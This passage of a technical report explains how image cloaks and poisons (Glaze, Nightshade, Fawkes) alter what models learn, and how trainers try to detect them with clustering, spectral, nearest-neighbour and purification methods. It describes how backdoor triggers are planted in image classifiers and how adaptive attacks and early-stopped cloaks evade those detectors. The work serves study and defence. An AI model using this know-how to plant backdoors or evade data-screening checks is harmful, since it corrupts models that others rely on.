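# Detecting poisoned or cloaked images before training, and why detectors may miss perturbations that change style only for the model

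## How an image can change for a model and not for a person

Image cloaking and image poisoning alter a picture so that people still see the same picture but a machine-learning model encodes it as something else. Software computes a small change δ and adds it to the pixel values of an image x. The altered image x + δ then goes online in place of the original. A model that later trains on it learns a false association, such as the wrong face for a name, the wrong style for an artist, or a cat for the word "dog".

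The change δ is called the perturbation. A cloak is a perturbation meant to stop a model from learning the true face or style in an image. A poisoned image is any image altered in a way that teaches a model something false, so cloaked images are one kind of poisoned image. Most cloaked images are also clean-label, meaning their captions still look correct to a person, so reading the captions will not catch them.

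In this report, the image owner is the person who alters the images. Some papers call this person the attacker and others the defender, depending on whether the paper aims to protect the model or the picture. The trainer is the person or company that collects images, perhaps screens them, and trains a model on them. Whether a trainer can find altered images before training depends a good deal on how models turn pixels into numbers.

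### From pixels to latent space

A 512 × 512 colour image is a list of 786,432 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Models mostly work with a shorter list, Φ(x), which a neural network called a feature extractor, Φ, computes from the image x. Each of these shorter lists is a point in the latent space, also called feature space, where similar images should lie close together.

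*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a text-to-image generator uses a feature extractor, Φ. During training, Φ turns each image x into a list of features, Φ(x), and a second network, G, learns to predict those features from the caption alone. When someone later types a prompt, G predicts features for it and a decoder turns them into a picture. The generator therefore learns from Φ(x) rather than from the image directly, so a perturbation that changes Φ(x) changes what the generator learns, even if it barely changes how the image looks to a person.

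The information an extractor keeps depends on its task. A face recogniser only has to tell people apart, so its latent space holds mainly identity. A generator's extractor has to keep enough for the decoder to rebuild the whole picture, including objects, their positions, colour and style.

In 2022 artists wrote to Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng, the University of Chicago computer scientists who had built Fawkes, a tool for cloaking photographs of faces. According to Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*, the artists asked whether Fawkes could protect a painting style, and the first answer was no. Shan and colleagues explain that a generator's features hold much more information than a face recognizer's, so shifting them by the same amount takes a larger perturbation, and a method that pushes on all features at once wastes most of it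 on shapes and positions. When the team adapted Fawkes to a generator's feature extractor and tried it on art, artists rated the protection successful in 41.0% of cases, compared with more than 93% for Glaze, the team's own tool, which concentrates on style.

### Why a small change can move a feature far

Take the simplest possible feature, a weighted sum. Each of the 786,432 pixel values has a weight, and the feature w·x is the total of values times weights. Adding a perturbation gives

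w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ

so the feature moves by w·δ. Suppose that every pixel value changes by exactly ε, up or down, and that the weights are roughly Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

If a coin toss decides each direction, the contributions mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and the typical (root-mean-square) shift is εσ times the square root of 786,432, or about 887εσ. If instead each direction matches the sign of the weight, up for positive and down for negative, no contributions cancel, and the shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Gaussian weights have an average absolute value of about 0.798σ, so the shift is roughly 627,000εσ.

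The second shift is about 700 times the first, though both perturbations change every pixel value by the same amount. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, so doubling the image's width and height doubles the ratio.

The argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which also showed the effect on a real classifier. A change the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image made the classifier mislabel a photograph.

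The figure of 700 should not be applied to real extractors. First, an extractor has many features, and a single perturbation usually cannot align with all the weight vectors at once, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out for classifiers with several outputs. Second, deep networks are not weighted sums. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave almost as if they were, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found networks markedly less linear along adversarial directions than along random ones. The example does show that the direction of a perturbation can matter far more than its size, so adding random noise to a picture is a poor way to predict the effect of a cloak of the same strength.

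### How a cloak is computed, and the budget that limits it

Real cloaks come from a search through the deep network itself. The idea of targeting features goes back to Sabour and colleagues. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) summarises their method, which finds an image that looks like x but whose activations inside the network resemble those of some other image. When Sabour and colleagues converted the activations back into pictures, the pictures resembled the other image.

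In general form, for a target image y, the software looks for the δ that solves

minimise the distance between Φ(x + δ) and Φ(y), subject to size(δ) ≤ p

The target might be another person's face, a picture of another object, or the same painting redone in another style. The software runs x + δ through the extractor, measures the distance to Φ(y), and computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would shorten that distance. It changes every value slightly in that direction, corrects the result if it exceeds the limit p, and repeats, typically a hundred times or more. In one common version, each step uses only the sign of the gradient, which amounts to repeating the linear example with new weights each time.

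The limit p is the perturbation budget. The simplest budget caps the change in each pixel value, for instance at 8 steps out of 255. This cap is easy to enforce but doesn't reflect where people notice changes, since a step that is visible in a clear sky is invisible in foliage.

For this reason Glaze and some other tools set the budget with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), a distance meant to agree with human judgement. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* because per-pixel distances can be badly wrong. For example, a blurred picture looks very different from the original even though the pixel distance between them is rather small. They collected 484,000 human judgements, most of them on which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original, and found that the internal features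 of image networks matched people's answers much better than older measures.

*AEROBLADE* (2024) describes how to calculate the LPIPS distance between two images. Both images go through a classification network, commonly VGG16. At each of five layers, the software scales the activations with learned weights, takes the difference between the two images' activations, and averages it over all positions. The LPIPS distance is the sum of these averages over the five layers, and it is zero for identical images.

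Shan and colleagues showed 1,156 artists pairs of original and cloaked works. At p = 0.05, more than 92% were willing to post the cloaked version on their own website. At p = 0.2, where the change is plainly visible, about a third were still willing.

LPIPS is slightly awkward as a budget because it is itself a distance in a network's feature space. Goodfellow and colleagues had already objected to treating such distances as perceptual, because images that look identical can have very different features. The judgements behind LPIPS concern blur, noise, compression and the output of image-processing software, not perturbations optimised against a network. A low score is good evidence that a change is hard to see, but not a guarantee. Scientific American reports that the changes are sometimes noticeable, especially to the artist who made the work.

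### How far the features really move

Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation*, compared how much three protection methods change an image's pixels and its latent, using anime, artworks, landscapes and portraits. After both spaces were put on a common scale, the largest change in the latent could be ten times the largest change in the pixels. They concluded that the extractor is the weak point of an image generator, and that the part that generates the image is much harder to attack.

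Moving an image's features ten times as far does not necessarily bring them close to those of another kind of image. In classifiers, however, it often does. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that the features of altered images mostly lay close to those of real images of the target class, and in many cases well away from those of their original class.

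*VOID* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 protection methods in the latent space of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open image generator. It measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. On average, altered images had a similarity of about 0.65 to their originals and very little similarity to the targets they were supposed to imitate.

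Qiu and colleagues trace part of this to the extractor's two branches. One outputs a mean, which carries the picture's content, and the other outputs a spread, which represents uncertainty. Across five extractors, the mean had an average sensitivity of 0.78, so it shrinks a perturbation slightly, while the spread had an average sensitivity of 6.5, so it amplifies one.

This is in some tension with Xue and colleagues' account of a fragile extractor, though the two teams measured change differently. A few features can change a lot while the list as a whole still points in roughly the same direction. Qiu and colleagues also propose a rival method, so a poor result for existing ones helps their case. Even so, a similarity of 0.65 is a substantial change, equal to an angle of about 50 degrees.

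A detector has to distinguish cloaked images from clean ones, and an artist's clean works already vary in subject, palette and finish. If a cloak moves a painting no further than the usual distance between two of the artist's clean paintings, a test that looks for distant images is unlikely to detect it, even though the cloak may be enough to spoil training.

### Hiding a face, hiding a style, corrupting a concept

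Owners alter images for three different purposes. Fawkes hides a face. A recogniser trained on the cloaked photographs learns the wrong features for that person and should then fail to recognise them in an ordinary photograph. Glaze hides an artist's style, mainly from people who adapt an existing generator to imitate that artist using a couple of dozen works or fewer. Nightshade, from the same group, corrupts a concept. Its images are meant to change what a large generator produces for a word such as "dog", for every user, even though they make up only a tiny share of the training data.

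A change of style can be visible to people or exist only in a model's encoding of the image. Software can visibly repaint a photograph in the manner of Van Gogh. Glaze makes such a repainted picture, but only as the target y, which the artist never publishes. The published picture looks like the original, but its features have moved towards those of the repainted version. Cartoon Brew's *Artists Can Now Use Nightshade, A Tool That Corrupts Image-Generating AI Models* gives the example of a charcoal drawing that a model treats as an oil painting while a person still sees charcoal. Detecting a visible change of style is an ordinary classification problem. Changes only in the encoding are harder for a trainer to detect, because people can't reliably identify the altered pictures by looking at them.

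### Kinds of detector

A trained detector is a classifier taught with examples of both clean and altered images, so training it requires examples of the alteration in advance. These are fairly easy to get for a public tool, since the trainer can run it on as many clean images as needed. It is uncertain whether the detector will also work on images altered by a tool that was absent from the examples.

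An outlier detector learns what normal images look like and flags images that differ greatly from them. It doesn't need altered examples, but it does need images that the trainer knows are clean and that resemble the ones being tested. When Shan and colleagues tried one against Glaze, they gave it 20 known originals by the artist in question. A trainer who has just scraped a portfolio from the web may not have any such images.

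Clustering requires less at the start. An algorithm sorts images that share a label into two groups by their position in a latent space, and the trainer hopes that the altered images form their own group. The trainer needs the labels and a rule for deciding which group is the altered one, because the algorithm only separates the two.

A dataset filter scores every image, usually together with its caption, on a general measure such as how well the two match, and drops the lowest-scoring images. It needs a scoring model and a cut-off, but no knowledge of perturbations. Collectors of very large datasets already use such filters to remove bad captions.

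Detectors depend on the features they examine. A perturbation computed against one feature extractor may barely change the features another extracts. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) suggest this is probably why a caption-matching filter missed about half of their poisoned images. A network trained to match images with captions tends to pick up high-level content, while one trained to reconstruct images may depend more on fine detail.

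### Recall, precision and the base rate

Four quantities describe how well a detector does:

- Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of altered images that it flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of clean images that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged images that really are altered.
- The base rate is the share of altered images in the whole collection.

The first two belong to the detector and the type of image. Precision depends on the collection as well:

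precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator counts the altered images that the detector flags, and the second term below the line counts the clean ones.

The caption-matching filter in the Nightshade tests had 63% precision, 47% recall and a 10% false positive rate. These figures imply that about 27% of the images in that test were poisoned. The share in web collections is probably much lower. In a collection of a million images with 1% poisoned, the same filter would flag 4,700 of the 10,000 poisoned images and 99,000 clean ones, so its precision would fall to 4.5%. On a portfolio where the artist has cloaked half the pictures, a filter with the same recall and false positive rate would have 82% precision.

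At a base rate of one altered image in a hundred, a detector must be 99 times as likely to flag an altered image as a clean one for half of the images it flags to be altered. Precision figures from different experiments are therefore comparable only if the base rates are similar, and a trainer can learn little from a precision figure reported without its base rate.

### Who wants to find altered images

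Some trainers only want to guard a model. They are willing to lose the protected pictures, provided they do not lose too many clean ones as well. Losing clean images matters because, as Shan and colleagues observe in the Nightshade paper, unusual clean images help a generator with borderline cases, and these are the images a filter is likely to discard by mistake.

Other trainers want to use the protected art, so for them detection is a step towards removal. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) treats removal, or purification, as a separate aim from detection, in which the trainer estimates δ and subtracts it, ideally leaving the original x. One system, LightShed, does both. A false alarm does these trainers comparatively little harm, perhaps slightly degrading a clean picture, so they may tolerate a high false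 positive rate.

A third group would leave protected images out, which is what some owners want. Owners can already join opt-out lists, but Ben Zhao, in the University of Chicago's *Fighting back against AI piracy*, calls these a "mirage of consent", because companies need not honour them and outsiders could not prove a violation. The Nightshade team argue that if trainers learned to detect its images efficiently, the images would work as a "do-not-train" filter. The team's stated goal, quoted in Boing Boing's *Nightshade a new tool artists can use to poison AI models* (2024), is to make training on unlicensed images more expensive, rather than to break models, so that paying for licences becomes a realistic alternative.

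An owner of this kind loses nothing if the trainer discards the images a detector flags, but a trainer who cleans those images and keeps them would defeat the purpose of altering them.

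## Clustering tests for training images with hidden triggers

The first latent-space tests for altered training images came from work on backdoors in image classifiers. A backdoor makes a classifier give a chosen label, the target class, to any picture that contains a particular mark, the trigger. To plant one, an attacker adds the trigger to some training images and labels them as the target class. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, pasted a picture of a sticky note onto photographs of stop signs and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The resulting network classified ordinary stop signs correctly but classified stop signs with a sticky note as speed-limit signs.

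Mislabeled images that all share one trigger pattern should be easier to catch than cloaked images, because most cloaked images have correct labels and no shared pattern.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues reasoned that the poisoned network has different grounds for the same answer. It recognises a real speed-limit sign by the features of speed-limit signs, and a poisoned one by the features of a stop sign plus the note. The two kinds of image should therefore produce different activations. The test has five steps:

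1. Train a classifier on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Run every training image through it and keep the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the activations by label, and reduce each image's activations to 10 numbers.
4. Within each label, divide the images into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that places each point with the nearest of two centres.
5. Decide whether either group is poisoned.

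K-means returns two groups even for a clean class, so a further test is needed to decide whether either group is poisoned. One test compares the groups' sizes. In Chen and colleagues' 2018 experiments, clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while most classes with 15% poison split 85/15. Another test uses the silhouette score, which is near 1 when the two groups are compact and far apart and near 0 when they overlap. Chen and colleagues got the best results by retraining the network without the suspect group and then using it to classify that group. If the retrained network classifies most of the suspect images labeled "speed limit" as stop signs, they are poisoned.

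On handwritten digits with 10% poison, the clustering sorted 99.97% of images correctly. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, so nearly all of the separation came from the trained network.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also start from a network trained on the suspect data, but they score images one by one. For each class, the software averages the features of all the images and subtracts that average from each image's features. It then finds the direction v along which the class is most spread out, known as the top singular direction. The score of an image x is its squared distance from the average along v:

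score(x) = ((Φ(x) − class average) · v)²

The trainer guesses an upper limit ε on the share of poisoned images, removes the highest-scoring images from each class (a fraction 1.5ε of the class), and retrains. With ε = 5%, every class loses 7.5% of its images, including classes with no poison.

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the score must separate the two groups. Let μ_D be the mean of the clean features and μ_W the mean of the poisoned ones, and suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If ε is below one half, it is enough that

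‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Some cut-off on the distance along v then puts less than a fraction ε of each group on the wrong side. For a 5% poison share, the right-hand side is 6σ²/0.05 = 120σ², so the two means must be at least √120 σ ≈ 11σ apart. For a 1% share, they must be at least about 24σ apart.

The required distance depends on the poisoned share, ε, because mixing two groups adds variance along the line between their means, equal to ε(1 − ε) times the squared distance between them. With 5% of the images poisoned and the means at the minimum distance, the added variance is 0.0475 × 120σ² = 5.7σ², while the spread within the groups contributes at most σ² in any direction. The direction of greatest spread must therefore lie close to the line between the means. Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest workable constant, and a smaller distance may often be enough.

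Eleven standard deviations is less extreme than it sounds, because in a space of 64 independent features, each with standard deviation σ, two clean images picked at random are typically about 11σ apart. The test can therefore work even if no poisoned image lies unusually far from the clean ones, provided that all the poisoned images have moved the same way. Perturbations that push different images in different directions hardly shift the group's mean, however far each image moves, so the test is likely to find little. Cloaks may work this way.

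The 2018 experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs with ten classes and 5,000 training images in each. The trigger was a coloured pixel or a small X or L. In eight main examples with 250 poisoned images added to a class, one round of removal left between 0 and 57 of them. With 500 added, it left at most 7. The procedure failed on raw pixels, as activation clustering did.

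Both tests need a model already trained on the suspect data. Training one on CIFAR-10 takes little compute, but for a company about to train an image generator, training is the expensive step, so it would probably train a smaller classifier as a stand-in. It would then need class labels, and would have to hope the perturbations also affect the classifier's features.

### When the poisoned images are no longer a minority

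In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) reran both tests on CIFAR-10 with a small white square as the trigger. All the poisoned images go into one class, so a modest share of the dataset makes up a large share of that class. The last column gives AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

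| Poisoned share of dataset | Poisoned share of target class | Recall of activation clustering | AUROC of spectral score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
| 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.545 |

The backdoor worked in 97% of trials at the highest share of poisoned images. Tamang tentatively attributes clustering's failure to a rule that flags the smaller group only if it contains at most 35% of the class.

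Tamang does not explain why the spectral score fails, but the formula suggests a reason. When half of a class is poisoned, the class average lies midway between the clean and the poisoned images. Both groups are then equally far from it, and squaring removes the sign that would tell them apart. The proof by Tran and colleagues also applies only up to a poisoned fraction of one half.

If an artist had cloaked most of a portfolio, a trainer would have the same problem, or a worse one, because the clean images would stand out. Two-cluster tests on face cloaks also have this problem.

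Tamang also ran the clustering test on clean data, in five training runs that differed only in their random seed. The test flagged nothing in three runs, and flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of the images in the other two.

### Making poisoned and clean images overlap

Both tests assume latent separability, which means that poisoned and clean images of a class form separate clusters in the latent space of a network trained on them. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) raised early doubts about this assumption, using poisoned images that look correctly labelled and carry no visible trigger. Of 800 images, 100 were poisoned. Spectral signatures could flag 135 images, but for most pairs of classes the method found none of the poisoned ones.

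Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, set out to make the clusters merge. They argued that a network separates poisoned images because the trigger alone settles the label, so the network learns a very strong signal for it and can ignore the rest of the picture. Their attacks remove that shortcut in two ways:

- Some images with the trigger keep their true labels. The attacker adds the trigger to a set of pictures but mislabels only a half or a third of them. The network can no longer rely on the trigger alone and has to weigh it against the content of the picture.
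- The training images carry weak and varied triggers. In the blended version, the attacker cuts a faint overlay into 16 pieces and applies a random half of them to each image. The complete, stronger overlay appears only later, when the attacker uses the backdoor.

They mislabelled 150 images in CIFAR-10 and tried four tests, including SCAn and SPECTRE, two newer tests related to the 2018 methods. SPECTRE is a spectral test with a more robust estimate of the clean images' spread. The table gives the share of mislabelled images that each test removed.

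| Test | Plain patch | Plain overlay | Adaptive overlay | Adaptive patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 98.0% | 53.8% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Activation clustering | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 99.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 96.4% | 6.9% | 0% |

Without any defence, the adaptive attacks still succeeded in 76.5% (overlay) and 97.5% (patch) of cases. Activation clustering had already missed the plain overlay completely, so its zeros in the last two columns are weak evidence about the adaptive method. The clearest evidence is SPECTRE's fall from 96.4% to 6.9% when Qi and colleagues adapted the same kind of overlay.

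The poisoned and clean images don't overlap completely. The adaptive attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 mislabelled images. The two groups also still differed somewhat when Qi and colleagues fitted a straight boundary using the knowledge of which images were poisoned. Someone training a model doesn't have that knowledge, but a trained detector gets something like it from its examples.

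Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured ten attacks in the same way. On CIFAR-10 with 0.3% poison, an ordinary patch had a silhouette score of 0.355, while the adaptive patch scored 0.050 and still worked 92% of the time. Narcissus, a clean-label attack, scored −0.007 and worked 99% of the time, but its score rose to 0.491 with 5% poison. Tajalli and colleagues warn against reading a low score as stealth without checking that the attack worked. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, the adaptive patch scored −0.046 at 0.3% poison, but the backdoor succeeded less than 1% of the time.

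Clean-label attacks, which leave labels correct, matter most for the comparison with cloaks. Tran and colleagues attributed the spectral signature to the changed label, which makes the trigger a strong clue that the network amplifies. When the label is correct, the network can also use the rest of the image to classify it, so amplifying the trigger helps less. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports that spectral signatures had 0% recall against a faint clean-label perturbation on CIFAR-10 at a 15% false positive rate, whereas flagging images at random at that rate would have caught about 15% of the poisoned images.

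Poor settings may explain some detection failures. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) retested the method on models of program code and found the usual configuration suboptimal in more than two thirds of attack scenarios. It is unclear how far this finding applies to images.

### Feature collision and the nearest-neighbour check

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced the attack most like a cloak, feature collision. It has no trigger. The attacker picks a target image t, say one particular aeroplane, and a base image b, say a frog, and searches for the image x that minimises

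‖Φ(x) − Φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

This is the same search used to make a cloak, except that the target is the aeroplane and the search penalises changes to the frog's pixels, with weight β, instead of capping them at a fixed budget.

People correctly label the resulting image "frog". A classifier that learns from it has to treat the image's position in latent space as frog, so it is likely to label the real aeroplane, which sits at almost the same position, "frog" as well.

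When Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network that told dogs from fish, one poisoned image was enough to make it misclassify the target image in all 1,099 trials. This was easy for the attacker because the layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 images to fit. When they retrained every layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, one poisoned image was no longer enough. The network adjusted its early layers until the poisoned frog's features were back among those of other frogs, and it still classified the target as an aeroplane. With about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint overlay of the target, the attack succeeded up to 60% of the time.

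A detector for feature collision works best with a network that has not been trained on the poisoned images, because that training can undo the displacement the detector is meant to detect. The backdoor tests, by contrast, require a network that has learned from the poisoned images.

In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used a network trained only on clean images to test for feature collision. For every image in the suspect set, their method finds the k images with the nearest features. If the image's own label is not the most common label among them, the trainer drops the image. For example, a poisoned image labelled "frog" fails the check because most of its nearest neighbours are labelled "aeroplane".

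The neighbour check, which compares labels, caught 799 of 800 poisoned images and removed 0.6% of the clean ones. A test that dropped the images farthest from the centre of their class caught 395, and a one-class support vector machine, another outlier detector, caught 168. The neighbour check had a smaller advantage against the convex polytope attack, whose poisoned images surround the target instead of colliding with it. It caught all 510 poisoned images and the distance test caught 509, but the distance test removed 9.1% of the clean images, compared with 4.3% for the neighbour check.

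Each feature-collision attack used 50 poisoned images. In a training set of 50,000, the check would remove about 300 clean images along with them, so only about one in seven removed images would be poisoned.

The choice of k matters because poisoned images can be among each other's k nearest neighbors, where their shared label counts in their favor. They cannot form a majority if k is more than twice the number of poisoned images near the target. Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to between one and two times the size of a class, and copying the images of small classes until all classes are equally large. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which proposes a stronger attack, confirms that the check catches every poisoned image once k is about twice the number of poisoned images. It also finds that the check tends to fail when the poisoned images outnumber the target's true class, and becomes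 less effective when the target belongs to no class in the training set.

All of this depends on discrete labels. The check counts how many neighbours have exactly the same label, which works when 5,000 images are all called "frog". Captions scraped from the web are nearly all different, so usually no caption is the most common and every image would fail. A trainer could use artists' names as labels, but a clean harbour scene could then fail because its nearest neighbours may well be other artists' harbours. The collection may also contain too few images in the cloak's target style for their label to be the most common among the cloaked image's neighbours. TraceGuard, a later filter for image-caption pairs, combines several features instead.

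### A trigger made of visible style

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, used a change of style as the trigger. They trained an image-translation network on 250 sunset photographs to give any picture the look of a sunset, and labelled the converted pictures as the target class. At first the classifier learned only the purplish tint, and a simple colour filter could set off the backdoor. Cheng and colleagues then retrained it repeatedly on correctly labelled images containing such simple features, until it responded to subtler parts of the style. This required control over the training, which the owner of a cloaked image does not have.

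They write that people can hardly tell that a picture has the trigger. Tajalli and colleagues measured the LPIPS distance between original and converted pictures, which averaged 0.165 on CIFAR-10 and 0.335 on Imagenette. For artworks, a distance of 0.2 is plainly visible, though values for such different images are only roughly comparable. The claim and the measurements can both be right, because a trainer who sees only the converted picture may take it for an ordinary photograph at sunset, while anyone with the original beside it would notice the change.

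The style trigger also separated clearly in latent space, with a silhouette score of 0.519 on CIFAR-10 at 5% poison, slightly above the score for the ordinary patch. This is expected from the 2018 papers, since the poisoned images all had a wrong label and shared a style. It is weak evidence about cloaked images, which keep both their labels and their visible style.

### Telling a trigger from a natural feature

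Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no test can find triggers in general, because nothing in the data distinguishes a planted trigger from a natural feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats without changing the labels. A classifier trained on the altered dataset leaned towards "cat" whenever they added a hat to a picture of something else. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph likewise pushed a standard classifier towards "tennis ball", although they had not altered its training data.

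Every detector must therefore assume something about the clean images or the attack. Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume latent separability. Other methods assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned images do not help accuracy on clean ones. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it, as Qi and colleagues did.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on images with that feature changes when the training set gains one more such image. To illustrate the definition, they put a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data, though their actual detector uses an approximation that needs less computation. The assumption is hard for an attacker to evade, because if the trigger is not the strongest feature, some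 natural feature would make a better backdoor.

A portfolio can also contain natural clusters. If an artist works in both oils and watercolours, a two-way split may separate the two media and miss the cloaks. Tamang suggests that natural subgroups within a class could explain the false alarms on clean CIFAR-10 images, but has not confirmed it.

### Cleaning every image

A trainer can also skip detection and pass every image through a network that rebuilds it, as Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025) do in *PUREVQ-GAN*. An encoder turns a CIFAR-10 image into an 8 × 8 grid of feature vectors, the software replaces each vector with the nearest of 512 learned ones, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. The replacement tends to remove small perturbations. Training the network against a second one that distinguishes rebuilt images from real ones keeps the output sharp. Neither network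 needs a clean dataset, and both learned from data with 1% poison.

The attacks that Branch and colleagues tested succeed about 44% to 46% of the time without a defence. Cleaning the images reduced the success rate to 0% for Gradient Matching and Bullseye Polytope, two clean-label attacks without triggers, and to 1.64% for Narcissus. Accuracy on clean images was between 91% and 95%. The method needs only one pass per image, so it is more than 50 times faster than cleaners that refine each image in hundreds of steps. JPEG compression stopped the attacks almost as well (0%, 0% and 1.78%), but accuracy was about one to three points lower.

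These results are for 32 × 32 photographs and a classifier, and the attacks were not designed to survive this kind of cleaning. For art, the harder problem may be that rounding also removes fine brushwork and paper grain, small details that a generator needs to imitate an artist. The method also does not identify the altered images, so it cannot help a trainer who wants to leave them out.

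## Face cloaks tested by distance in feature space

Activation clustering and spectral signatures find poisoned images by how they differ from clean images of the same class. When someone cloaks every photo they post, the class has no clean images to compare them with. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) dealt with this case in *Fawkes*, which introduced the face cloak of that name. They tried to detect their own cloaks with two distance tests, then adjusted the cloaks to get past each one.

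### How Fawkes moves a face

Suppose that Alice wants to post photos of herself without helping a face-recognition company learn her face. The ideal cloak would move the features of each photo x as far as possible from their true position:

maximise the distance between Φ(x) and Φ(x + δ), subject to size(δ) ≤ p

In practice, Fawkes runs the usual targeted search, using a photo of another person (the target) as y. Having a target speeds up the search and avoids the extreme feature values that maximising the distance alone could produce. An outlier detector would easily catch such values.

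To choose the target, the software draws candidates at random from a public dataset of faces and averages the features of each candidate's photos to get a centre. It picks the candidate whose centre is farthest from Alice's nearest photo. It then pairs each of Alice's photos with a random photo of the target and runs 1,000 optimisation steps. Every photo gets a different perturbation, so a trainer can't look for one common pattern and subtract it.

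The budget p limits DSSIM, a measure of perceived distortion that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. Shan and colleagues describe the change at p = 0.007 as barely detectable in a full-size colour photo. *LowKey* (2021), which introduces a competing tool, reports from experience with the software that the changes are noticeable, and mentions a New York Times journalist who found the cloaked photos heavily distorted.

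### Why the recogniser fails on unaltered photos

A trainer often takes an existing feature extractor and trains only a final layer that assigns names to regions of its latent space. Alice's cloaked photos lie near the target, so the layer learns to attach her name to that region. An unaltered photo, say from a street camera, still maps to her true position. No training photo with her name is there, so the recogniser gives the name of someone else whose photos are nearby.

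The trainer's collection must include other people, though it need not include the target. Shan and colleagues measured protection as the share of unaltered photos that the recogniser misidentified. On PubFig, a set of photos of public figures, protection was 68% when the recogniser was trained on only two people and above 99% when it was trained on more than six.

When Alice and the trainer used the same extractor, protection was 100%. With different extractors, the cloaks sometimes moved the features only slightly. Shan and colleagues largely solved this by computing the cloaks on extractors they had trained to resist small perturbations, which brought protection to 95% or more. These stronger cloaks also raised protection against the commercial service Face++ from 0% to 100%, though that trial used 82 photos of one of the researchers.

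In *FairDeFace*, Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues (2025) found much weaker protection with other recognisers and more varied faces. At its highest setting, Fawkes prevented identification in only 31% to 37% of cases. A cloak that moves the features less should be harder to detect by distance, but it also protects less, so a detection result is hard to interpret without the protection rate.

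### The missing clean baseline

Shan and colleagues point out that earlier detectors assume that poison affects only a small percentage of the training images. In a backdoored class, the clean majority shows where the class belongs. Fawkes moves the whole class, including its average, so measuring each photo's distance from that average no longer identifies the cloaked photos. *Ulixes* (2020), which presents another face cloak, similarly argues that cloaked images are not outliers, because they look like ordinary members of the wrong class.

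A trainer can still compare Alice's photos with other people's, or find unaltered photos of her elsewhere. Shan and colleagues tried both on FaceScrub, a set of photos of several hundred public figures. They assumed that the trainer knew which extractor Alice had used, an assumption that favours the detector.

### Looking for two people who are too close

A trainer who has no original photos of Alice but does have photos of the target can detect the cloaked class by its position in feature space. An effective cloak moves Alice's features very close to the target's. Shan and colleagues found that the distance between the centres of the cloaked and target classes was 3 standard deviations smaller than the average distance between other classes. The test requires photos of the target, but these come from a public dataset that a trainer could also download.

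Three standard deviations is less convincing when comparing many pairs. Among 500 people there are 124,750 pairs, and if the distances followed a bell curve, about 170 clean pairs would be at least this close by chance. Shan and colleagues do not give a false positive rate, so we don't know how many clean people the test would flag.

The photo's owner can respond by stopping the cloak's optimisation early. In a second run, the software stopped once a cloaked photo's distance from the target photo had fallen to 20% of its original value. Protection stayed at 100%, and Shan and colleagues write that the remaining distance was large enough to evade the test.

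They do not say how large the gap was in standard deviations, but their first result allows a rough estimate. A distance can't be negative, so a pair can be 3 standard deviations below the average only if the standard deviation is at most a third of the average. If the target started at 1.5 times the average distance, stopping at 20% of that would leave a distance of 0.3 times the average, which is at least 2.1 standard deviations below the average. At 2.1, the cloak would pass a cut-off of 3 but fail a cut-off of 2, and the lower cut-off would flag many more clean pairs.

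### Looking for one person in two places

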